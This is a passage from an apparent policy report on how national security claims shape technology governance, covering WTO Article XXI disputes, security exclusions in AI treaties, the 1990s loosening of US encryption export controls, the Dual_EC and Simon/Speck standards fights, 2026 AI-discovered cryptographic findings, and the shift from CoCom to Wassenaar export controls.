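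Later that month, the United States lost a case over origin labels. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the United States had required goods made there to be marked as made in China. The WTO (2022) panel found that this discriminated against Hong Kong and that the United States had not shown an emergency. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, report that the panel reached the second finding because neither the United States nor any other member had broken off diplomatic or economic relations with China or Hong Kong, and because American measures had touched only some areas of policy. They doubt that stronger evidence would have changed the result.

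### Appeals to a body that no longer sits

None of these rulings against Saudi Arabia or the United States took effect. A panel's report binds the parties only when the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every member, adopts it. Members adopt reports almost automatically unless one side appeals, in which case they must wait for the Appellate Body to finish. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case and has not had them since December 2019, so an appeal now postpones adoption indefinitely. Until adoption, the losing side has no duty to change its measure, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

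Saudi Arabia appealed in this way, which lawyers call appealing "to the void". Saudi Arabia and Qatar later restored relations and settled, and in April 2022 Qatar gave up seeking adoption of the panel report. The United States appealed the steel and labelling rulings. The law firm Wiley's alert *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* explains that the deadlock put the steel disputes on hold indefinitely, so the United States did not have to remove its duties.

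The United States caused the deadlock by blocking the appointment of new Appellate Body judges, which requires consensus among WTO members. *WTO: Two panels established, US again blocks AB appointments* (Kanth, 2025) reported that in June 2025 the United States blocked a proposal by 130 countries to fill the vacancies, the 88th time it had done so. Law360 later reported the 100th block in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

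The blockade matters to the common claim because, if security concerns explain it, the security frame has disabled a whole system of enforcement. Steil and Harding (2024), in *Soaring Abuse of "National Security" Exceptions Has Wrecked the Multilateral Trading System*, write that Washington acted to protect its security defence from challenge. The timing suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The blockade began in 2017, before the steel duties and before any WTO panel had ruled on Article XXI, and American officials had long complained that the judges exceeded their powers. Maruyama and Wolff (2023), in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, claim more cautiously that the dispute over security is a major obstacle to American acceptance of any repair.

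The United States also appeals into the void in disputes that have nothing to do with Article XXI. In January 2026, a panel reported on American tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes clean energy. The United States appealed, according to LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026). Trade rules in general have become harder to enforce, including against security measures. Some WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them.

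Governments still bring complaints. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Brazil sought a ruling on new American duties at a meeting on 24 November 2026. An unenforceable ruling may still help a government in negotiations or public argument. After the labelling case, Hong Kong's commerce secretary said that the affected goods made up about 0.1 percent of its exports, and that the point had been to defend its status as a separate customs territory. A published finding was useful for that purpose even without compliance.

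### China's complaint over chip controls

On 12 December 2022 China opened WTO case DS615 against American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment by filing a formal request for talks, *United States – Measures on Certain Semiconductor and Other Products* (2022). *Trade: China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports that China argued Washington had stretched national security too far. Taiwan asked to join the talks, citing its 26 percent share of the world's semiconductor revenue. In its reply, USTR reserved the American position that WTO dispute settlement cannot deal with national security.

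China could have requested a panel 60 days after asking for talks, but there is no sign that one was set up, and there has been no ruling. China has instead objected in public, and in June 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson again accused the United States of abusing export controls in the name of national security, as Xinhua (2026) reported in *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains*.

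One obvious reason for China to let the case rest is that Washington would appeal any defeat into the void. That can't be the only reason, because China brought the complaint about the Inflation Reduction Act and pursued it to a ruling. China may also have been reluctant to invite a ruling on export controls because it has its own, including on rare earths.

If DS615 reached a panel, the United States could rely on the clause about goods that indirectly supply a military establishment, which does not require it to show an emergency. The 2019 panel said in passing that measures under this clause need a close and genuine connection with their aim. But the same chip can be used to train a weapons system or a shopping assistant, and the earlier rulings did not settle how much military use is enough. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* describes how export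 controls, screening of foreign investment and, most recently, limits on outbound investment have multiplied around such dual-use goods. The first AI dispute to reach a panel could therefore be decided under a clause that gives governments more room than the emergency clause did.

### Two American proposals to end review

The United States has twice asked members to adopt an official interpretation of Article XXI that would reverse the 2019 ruling. Under both proposals, each member would judge its own security claims, but the proposals differ in what they offer a country harmed by another's security measure.

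The Biden administration's paper of December 2024 pointed such countries to the non-violation complaint. In this kind of complaint, a member argues that another member's measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably expect from the agreement, whether or not the measure broke a rule. If the complaint succeeds, the other member may keep the measure, but the two are supposed to agree on an adjustment, which can include compensation. For example, a country that lost steel exports to a security tariff might get lower tariffs on its textiles. The paper called this "rebalancing" and proposed guidelines for it.

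The Trump administration's March 2026 paper on WTO reform does not mention this remedy. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether the Trump administration still accepts non-violation complaints. Under the administration's interpretation, a panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. The administration argues that litigation over security is futile because no ruling will persuade a government to withdraw a measure it thinks essential.

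The difference matters for economic tools because a non-violation complaint attaches an economic cost to a security measure without asking anyone to judge the threat. A government that uses the exception freely would therefore still face some expected cost. Such a complaint may be hard to win, though, because the complainant has to show that it could not have foreseen the measure. This becomes more difficult once every member has formally agreed that security measures are always allowed.

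Compensation by retaliation is also worth least to the countries that have lost the most trade. When Nicaragua complained to GATT about the American trade embargo of 1985, the panel's mandate barred it from examining the security claim, much as the 2026 proposal would. The panel considered a non-violation remedy but proposed none. Trade between the two countries had already been cut off, so letting Nicaragua suspend its own obligations would have restored nothing.

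Members hurt by the steel duties had also tried to offset them on their own. China responded with tariffs, claiming that the American duties were really safeguards, which are temporary protections that trading partners may offset. In 2023 a panel ruled against China, the first American win in the series according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. Panels had thus found both the American security tariffs and China's retaliation unlawful.

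An official interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the WTO's 166 members, and many governments had welcomed the ruling that the proposed interpretation would overturn. Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026 without adopting it. A later two-day meeting of the General Council, which acts for the members between ministerial conferences, ended with no concrete decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The panels' interpretation of Article XXI therefore still stands, though a member that loses a dispute can avoid the consequences.

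### Counting national security notices

Members sent the WTO 3 notices citing national security in 2018, and Steil and Harding counted 95 in 2024. Of those 95, 66 came from lower-income and lower-middle-income countries, which had sent almost none in 2019. The notices covered products including cocoa beans, animal feed, alcoholic drinks and doorframes. Steil and Harding conclude that governments are using security as a cover for protectionism.

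The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because members file these notices under a separate agreement on technical barriers to trade, not as defences under Article XXI. That agreement requires governments to announce many draft product rules in advance and state their purpose, and it lists national security among the legitimate purposes, along with health and the prevention of fraud. A government that cites national security in a notice is not asking to be released from any obligation. It may have named several purposes at once, and the rise may partly reflect poorer countries reporting more of their rules of every kind. Still, the notices about cocoa and doorframes suggest that officials now use the label loosely.

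Governments are also cooperating when they notify a WTO committee of security rules, since notice lets other members comment before the rules take effect. The security label therefore does not always take an issue out of the regime.

WTO members can raise objections to one another's measures without litigation, and some of these objections are later resolved. The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) covers 241 concerns that members raised in the council on trade in goods between 1995 and May 2026. By the end of October 2026, the members that raised them had reported 46 as resolved and 39 as partly resolved, or 35 percent in total. The other 156 were either unresolved or had no reported outcome, so the true share may be higher. The count gives only a rough idea of what discussion achieves in ordinary trade disputes, because it cannot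 show that discussion in the council produced the results. It also does not separate security measures from others, so it cannot show whether discussion achieves less when a government cites security.

The evidence on publicity in the American paper of March 2026 is less encouraging. By the last meeting of the WTO's subsidies committee in 2025, 113 members had not submitted that year's required report on their subsidies. According to the paper, the only deterrent is naming and shaming by other members, which is too weak. Subsidy reports seldom bear on national survival, so naming and shaming can fail even when no security claim is involved.

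### AI instruments that leave security out

Governments negotiating new rules on AI can avoid arguments about exceptions by excluding security from the start. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, did this in its Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024. The EU's AI Act of the same year and the UN General Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI also exclude security, though the exclusions differ in scope.

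| | Left outside | Still covered |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | National defence altogether, and activities to protect national security interests if a party chooses not to apply the convention to them | Other public uses of AI that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems that people market, put into service or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Systems that also have a civilian or law enforcement use |
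| UN General Assembly resolutions | The military domain | The non-military domain, with no separate exclusion for national security |

The Council of Europe's AI convention lets parties exempt national security activities on the understanding that these activities still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Its exclusion for national defence has no such condition. The EU AI Act exempts systems only if they are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it covers a system that a company sells to both an army and hospitals, and a military system once somebody uses it for civilian purposes. The Act does not affect member states' responsibility for national security, even when they hire a private company to do the work.

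The United States sponsored the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI, and China sponsored another that July. Both concern non-military AI, as does the 2025 resolution that set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. These resolutions are not binding, so excluding military AI releases governments from recommendations rather than legal duties. The Assembly took up military AI in a separate resolution in December 2024, which moved the subject to another forum within the UN.

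These exclusions fit the common claim only partly. Governments kept military AI out of the bodies that deal with civilian AI, but those bodies had not covered it before, so they withdrew nothing. The boundary also depends on how a system is used, so officials cannot remove a commercial chatbot from the EU's rules merely by describing it as vital to national security. The harder problem is that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a system counts as military, because the institution that could check has no authority over military systems.

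### Using the exception to enforce an AI agreement

Article XXI can also protect governments that enforce an AI agreement. Suppose the parties respond to a serious breach by raising tariffs on the violator or refusing to sell it chips. If the violator belongs to the WTO, those penalties would probably break WTO rules against discrimination and export bans. The parties would then need a legal defence, and the security exception in Article XXI provides several.

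The safest exception is paragraph (c), which covers sanctions that the Security Council has ordered. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, can each veto such an order, so the paragraph can't be used against them. The clause on military supplies could cover a ban on selling chips, but hardly a tariff on furniture from the violating country. To justify broad penalties, the parties would have to show an emergency in international relations. Evidence that a government was secretly building a dangerous system for military use might qualify, but a missed reporting deadline would not.

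The way panels identify emergencies favours severe, collective penalties over mild ones. In the Russian case the panel treated other countries' sanctions as evidence of how grave the situation was, and in the Saudi case the panel gave weight to the decision by Saudi Arabia and its neighbours to cut all ties with Qatar. Japan objected that it was "circular reasoning" for a member to prove an emergency by pointing to its own reaction. In the labelling case the lack of any wider break in relations counted against the United States. Parties that impose a modest tariff and otherwise trade as usual would therefore have a weaker defence than parties that sever relations together. This conflicts with a facilitative procedure, in which penalties start small.

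Some regional trade agreements give states more latitude to enforce penalties. The agreement between Canada and the EU protects action to carry out a party's "international obligations for the purpose of maintaining international peace and security", without limiting these to obligations under the UN Charter. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has similar wording and does not list circumstances that must exist before a party can rely on it. If an AI agreement stated that its obligations served peace and security, penalties under it might fall within both clauses. But each clause excuses only breaches of its own agreement, so states imposing the penalties would still need a defence under GATT.

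The parties to an AI agreement could get an exemption for their penalties without claiming an emergency by asking WTO members for a waiver, as governments did in 2003 for their restrictions on trade in conflict diamonds. They could also promise in advance not to challenge penalties that follow the agreement's procedures. Either arrangement would allow small penalties as well as large ones.

A government that violated an AI agreement could not use Article XXI to excuse the original breach, because the article releases members only from their trade obligations. Whether a government can cite national security to ignore limits on AI depends on the terms of the AI agreement. If its drafters copied paragraph (a) of Article XXI, any party could withhold the information needed to detect a violation, and the other parties might never establish that one had occurred.

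## Encryption as a case of security control and its partial reversal

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War its main users were armies, spies and diplomats, and the United States restricted its export as it did that of weapons. By 2000 the government had given up most of those controls, even though encryption still hindered its spies and police. The issue therefore moved from security control towards ordinary regulation, the opposite direction from the one commonly claimed.

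### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, software that kept messages secret was on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of arms. A company that wanted to export it had to register with the department and apply for a licence. The department then consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. An illegal export could bring ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Most dual-use goods were instead on the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department administered under separate rules (National Research Council, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996).

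Officials judged most encryption products by key length. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Under a 1992 deal with software companies, the government quickly approved exports of mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 idle computers. Finding a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work.

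The rules also applied to researchers, because "export" included posting code on the internet and could include explaining it to a foreigner inside the United States. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, asked the State Department whether he could publish his encryption method. Officials told him he needed a licence, and at first they required one even for the paper describing it. In 1994 the department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk of the same code. Phil Zimmermann, whose free program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, was under criminal investigation for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996.

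### The retreat from 1996 to 2000

In a memorandum of 15 November 1996, President Bill Clinton (1996) stopped treating commercial encryption as a defence article. He cited economic interests and said that the Commerce Department could control the technology without compromising national security. A rule published that December moved all encryption items except those designed or adapted for military use to the department's control list (Federal Register, 1996).

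The transfer changed the agency more than the frame. The text published with Clinton's *Executive Order 13026* (1996) provided for returning encryption to the Munitions List if a new export law did not allow adequate controls. The Justice Department gained a say in licensing, and the government used the prospect of easier exports to promote key recovery, a system in which a third party keeps a copy of the key for the police to obtain. The thresholds then rose in stages:

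| Date | What companies could export without an individual licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, after a quick review |
| December 1996 | The same, plus 56-bit products from companies that promised to develop key recovery, and key-recovery products of any length |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise, and longer keys for banks, insurers and some other users in approved countries |
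| January 2000 | Products of any key length to non-government users after one technical review, and retail products to governments too, except in seven embargoed countries |

Meanwhile, Bernstein sued. In 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that source code is speech and that the munitions rules unconstitutionally required permission to publish it. In 1997 she ruled against the Commerce rules as well. A divided appeals panel upheld that decision in May 1999, but the court withdrew the panel's opinion in September so that more judges could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a ruling from the Supreme Court.

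In December 1998 the United States also persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries then coordinated their export controls, to adopt common thresholds. These exempted products with keys of up to 56 bits, and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, from controls. This tightened controls for some members, because the arrangement had previously exempted mass-market software of any key length. The members dropped the 64-bit limit two years later.

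The American rule of January 2000 let people post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government. Encryption products were still regulated, since the rule kept some reviews, reporting duties and embargoes, and military encryption items stayed on the Munitions List.

### Why the government gave way

Court rulings explain only part of the change. The White House announced the liberalization on 16 September 1999, four months after the appeals panel ruled for Bernstein, and the lenient treatment of public source code directly addressed his complaint. However, his case concerned source code, and the new rules also freed finished products, which no court had ordered. Karn had lost a similar case in another court.

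Foreign supply had weakened the controls for years. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The government had known about foreign products in 1996 but refused to let their availability determine export policy. The November 1996 order stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and that questions about foreign availability were too sensitive for public disclosure or judicial review.

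That position became harder to hold between 1996 and 1999. Online commerce grew quickly, and browser makers had to produce a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, so the key length the administration was about to allow already looked inadequate. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. In securitization theory's terms, an audience the administration needed was rejecting its security claim, and this was visible before the policy changed.

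The framing of encryption also changed. The National Research Council's committee had argued in 1996 that encryption served national security by protecting companies from espionage and networks from attack. The White House made a similar argument in 1999, and paired the new rules with a request for $80 million to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence. Officials had therefore redefined what security required without conceding that encryption was harmless. Most plausibly, commercial loss, made worse by foreign supply, drove the reversal, the courts added pressure to loosen controls on source code, and the new frame made the retreat easier to defend.

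The encryption case is relevant to whether governments respond to a technology's danger or to how it is described. Encryption's threat to surveillance did not fall in the 1990s and probably grew as strong encryption spread. Governments loosened controls anyway because the controls were becoming more burdensome and less effective.

### The OECD and the internet engineers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued guidelines on encryption in March 1997, while the American controls were still in force. The eight principles included users' freedom to choose their encryption methods and market-driven development. The United States wanted support for key recovery, but the guidelines stated only that national policies may allow lawful access to keys or decrypted data, and called for those policies to respect the other principles as far as possible. The guidelines were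 not binding, but their wording left the United States without an international endorsement of key recovery.

In 1995, participants at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write the internet's technical standards, resolved to specify the best security available regardless of national policies. The meeting was in Danvers, Massachusetts. In August 1996 the IETF's leaders published a statement opposing export controls, limits on key length and compulsory key recovery. In 2000 the IETF declined to build wiretapping requirements into its standards.

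The law still affected its work despite these positions. The 1999 version of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, included deliberately weak options so that American companies could sell it abroad. Many servers kept supporting such options long after anyone needed them, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and servers into using them. The technical forum kept its agenda and its members, but a security rule made elsewhere made some of its output worse.

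### China's wireless standard

WAPI was a Chinese method for securing Wi-Fi. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use it, and later set the deadline at 1 June 2004. The security complaint behind it was genuine, since researchers had broken Wi-Fi's original encryption in 2001. But WAPI relied on a secret cipher, and the government gave the details to only a small group of Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of those companies, often a competitor, to sell their products in China.

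The US government treated China's requirement as a trade barrier. In March 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell, the commerce secretary and the trade representative protested in a joint letter, and Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China when the rule took effect. In April China postponed the requirement indefinitely. Economic pressure therefore worked against a measure that its sponsor justified on security grounds, although it protected commercial access and did not affect anything China considered vital.

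China then took WAPI to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national delegations vote on technical standards. WAPI competed there with 802.11i, the security standard from the engineering body that had created Wi-Fi. The Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in 2005 and accused its opponents of unfair tactics. China published the cipher in January 2006, but that March the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. The secrecy had hurt WAPI, but manufacturers around the world were also already building 802.11i, and it is unclear from the vote how much each factor mattered. China continued to take part in ISO and later pressed phone makers to support WAPI in China.

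### Dual_EC and the rejection of Simon and Speck

A later dispute centered on distrust of the NSA. Encryption needs random numbers that outsiders cannot predict, and the agency had designed a generator for them called Dual_EC. Ashur and Luykx report in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO adopted it in November 2005, before the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did.

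Dual_EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of the first coordinate of the point sQ, and then takes the first coordinate of sP as its next secret. Working back from sQ to s is infeasible. But suppose the designer chose the points so that P = dQ and kept d. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and anyone who knows d can turn one output into the generator's next secret and predict everything after it. The output omits 16 bits, so the eavesdropper has to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the danger in 2007. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, and NIST soon advised against using Dual_EC.

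That same summer the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to an ISO working group in the autumn of 2014. The NSA told the group that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers, and that it had certified the strongest versions for protecting U.S. national security systems.

The delegates had little reason to trust the first assurance, because an agency hiding a weakness would have given it too. They wanted to know how the designers had chosen the ciphers' structure and parameters. The business school ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* notes that the NSA had published the ciphers without the security analysis or explanation of design criteria that cryptographers normally expect. Ashur and Luykx (2018), two of the leading opponents,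 accused the agency of "constantly and systematically" refusing to give details in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*. The NSA released a design rationale in 2017, but they said that many questions remained open.

The NSA retreated to the stronger versions of the ciphers, and in April 2018, after more than three years of discussion, the group rejected those as well. Outside researchers had not broken the full ciphers, but public tests could not settle the matter because the delegates feared that the NSA knew of an attack nobody outside had discovered. They therefore demanded more proof because the NSA was the sponsor. The rejection may have deprived ISO of two sound and efficient ciphers. The agency's willingness to protect American secrets with them was some evidence in their favour, though Dual_EC had shown that a designer can build in a weakness that only the designer can use.

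Suspicion of the NSA decided the vote, but the working group continued its work and the United States stayed in it. The group's standard already included two lightweight ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA, and the 2019 edition added LEA, from South Korea. ISO also published standards in November 2018 for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. Delegates who distrusted a security agency could use the group's procedure to require an explanation and to reject the agency's proposal if the explanation was inadequate.

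### Open and secret findings in 2026

AI has since made it much faster to find weaknesses in encryption. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack by one of the company's AI models on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate NIST standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key in the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, and Anthropic announced the result on NIST's public forum the same day. The newsletter Qtonic Quantum reports that Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and that they withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the announcement.

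The results of November 2026 were a harder test because they concerned standards that companies were already adopting. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of today's encryption, so NIST has issued post-quantum standards meant to resist attacks by them. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic shared an attack on some of these problems with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it on 30 November.

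The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) described the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. According to the assessment, the computation the new attack requires grows more slowly than expected as n, one dimension of the lattice, increases. The NIST standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so the speed-up does not help much against them. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks that were already impractical.

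The panel expected the attack to improve. It advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine methods based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried and which systems had resisted. On 1 December, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits reached the same main conclusion in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), writing that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Outsiders could check the panel's reasoning because the mathematics was public.

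The US government handled another set of findings very differently. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that each had found such weaknesses separately. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, and that they were withholding their methods after consulting the government about what to disclose.

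Nobody outside could check those findings. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, a collection of early reactions, Tsai (2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who guessed from the agency's advice that a common family of 256-bit elliptic curves was affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST's statement named no algorithms and apparently addressed only the published lattice work. He thought the NSA, despite its reputation, had become the most useful source of technical information. That is a partial transfer of that role from the civilian standards agency to the security agency, though NIST still sets the standards and plans a new timetable for retiring the old ones.

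Researchers who find a flaw often withhold the details until users can fix it, but the reported controls on research go further. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. VandeHei (2026) also reported the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but was unsure whether every company had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports the agency's denial. In early December, it was still unclear whether the proposals would become binding.

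If they did, they would reach further into research than the old export rules. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) objects to slowing research at all, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that testing encryption strengthens it. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, replies that governments can largely restrict work of this kind in practice, and that halting it at three companies might gain from a few months to two years. The disagreement depends on how soon others catch up. In 1999 suppliers in 35 countries already sold encryption, but in 2026 a few American companies were ahead, and estimates of China's lag ranged from about three months to a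 year.

The two sets of findings came from the same field within weeks of each other, and officials cared about security in both cases, so security stakes do not always end open review. But the published attack did not threaten anything in use, while the secret ones did, so the comparison can't show whether the secrecy resulted from the danger itself or from how the agency saw it.

### How far one case reaches

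Encryption disproves the claims that security control is always permanent and that it always stops technical bodies from working. A single case cannot show how often controls loosen, and encryption attracts attention partly because its controls did loosen. A fair estimate would have to include technologies that stayed restricted.

Two features of the 1990s also limit the comparison with AI. Anyone with an ordinary computer could write and copy encryption software, while training the most advanced AI models takes large numbers of specialized chips, which governments can restrict more easily. States also had not agreed to forgo encryption, so no government had to decide whether to punish another for breaking such an agreement. The closest test of compliance tools was the American pressure over WAPI, where China gave up a market rule but kept the technology.

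## Export controls, satellites and telecommunications standards

Encryption was on a long list of goods that the United States and its allies had agreed not to sell freely to communist countries. The body that kept the list existed solely for security, so its history shows how governments cooperate on a technical subject that they all treat as a security matter. Security controls on commercial satellites, hacking tools and mobile-phone standards, by contrast, affected people who were cooperating for other reasons.

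### From CoCom's veto to Wassenaar's lists

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It kept lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods. If a company wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items to the Soviet bloc, its government had to ask the other members for an exception, and a single objection could stop the sale. No treaty obliged a government to respect the objection, which may be why the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes CoCom as having no veto.

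The United States was willing to punish companies from allied countries that evaded export controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Trading of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. After the sales became public, Congress banned imports from both companies for three years. Treating the sales as a security issue made it easier to use trade restrictions, even against allies' companies.

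CoCom closed in March 1994. Negotiations on a successor had begun the previous November, and NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* also records a decision to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996, with Russia as a founding member. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* describes it as a move away from using export controls against a particular group of adversaries. Its members try to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods anywhere.

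| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at the end, all American allies | 42, including Russia and Ukraine |
| Target | Communist countries | No named country |
| Sale of a listed item | One member's objection could stop a sensitive sale | Each government decides for itself |
| Sale that another member has refused | Members were not to undercut the refusal | A member may approve it |
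| Changes to the lists | By consensus | By consensus |

Members therefore gave up their veto over one another's sales but kept their veto over the control lists. The remaining veto mattered little while members broadly agreed on what was dangerous.

### What Russia has blocked since 2022

Wassenaar members negotiate in confidence, so outsiders cannot check who objected to which proposal. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) said only that Russia was "reported" to have blocked important controls on emerging technologies. The Commission was blunter in its explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), where it blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that the export control regimes agreed in 2024. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm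 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure of several proposed Wassenaar controls to a Russian veto.

The blockage is partial, since members still maintain the control lists even though the major additions have failed. They adopted some new controls in late 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). In 2025 they revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

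A short list of changes would not by itself prove obstruction. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods and does not include Russia, made only small changes to its lists in 2023, adding one chemical and adjusting the entry on toxic gas monitors. Wassenaar was slow before the war too, and CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* puts the time needed to add a technology at up to three years. Better evidence of Russia's role is that governments that no longer waited for its consent then adopted similar controls within months of one another.

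The other members could not expel Russia, because Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure and creating one would need Russia's agreement. CSIS adds that trying to expel it might drive out other members. The members also did not want to start again with a new arrangement, because many countries, including some outside Wassenaar, base their own laws on its lists.

### Parallel controls outside the arrangement

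France imposed national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February 2024. By October, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, Australia, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway had tightened or updated their controls. In September, the United States added an incentive by letting companies export certain new technologies without an individual licence to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries had introduced or announced such controls, and the scheme covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for every technology.

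The European Union's common export control list follows the international regimes, and the Commission wrote in January 2024 that, outside a few narrow areas, it could not impose uniform controls that the regimes had not agreed. But EU law lets the Commission update the list to match commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" those regimes. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that all of them had accepted, as members of Wassenaar, commitments to control additional items. The Commission used these commitments as the legal basis for adding items that Wassenaar, where agreement was blocked, had not adopted. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that they included quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits.

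This workaround has become routine. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives both these commitments and the regimes' own decisions as reasons for updating the EU list. The next update again combined the two (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026) and took effect on 20 November 2026 (AEB, *Check your material master*, 2026). Britain planned a similar update for early December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announces both the changes that Wassenaar agreed in 2025 and separate controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing.

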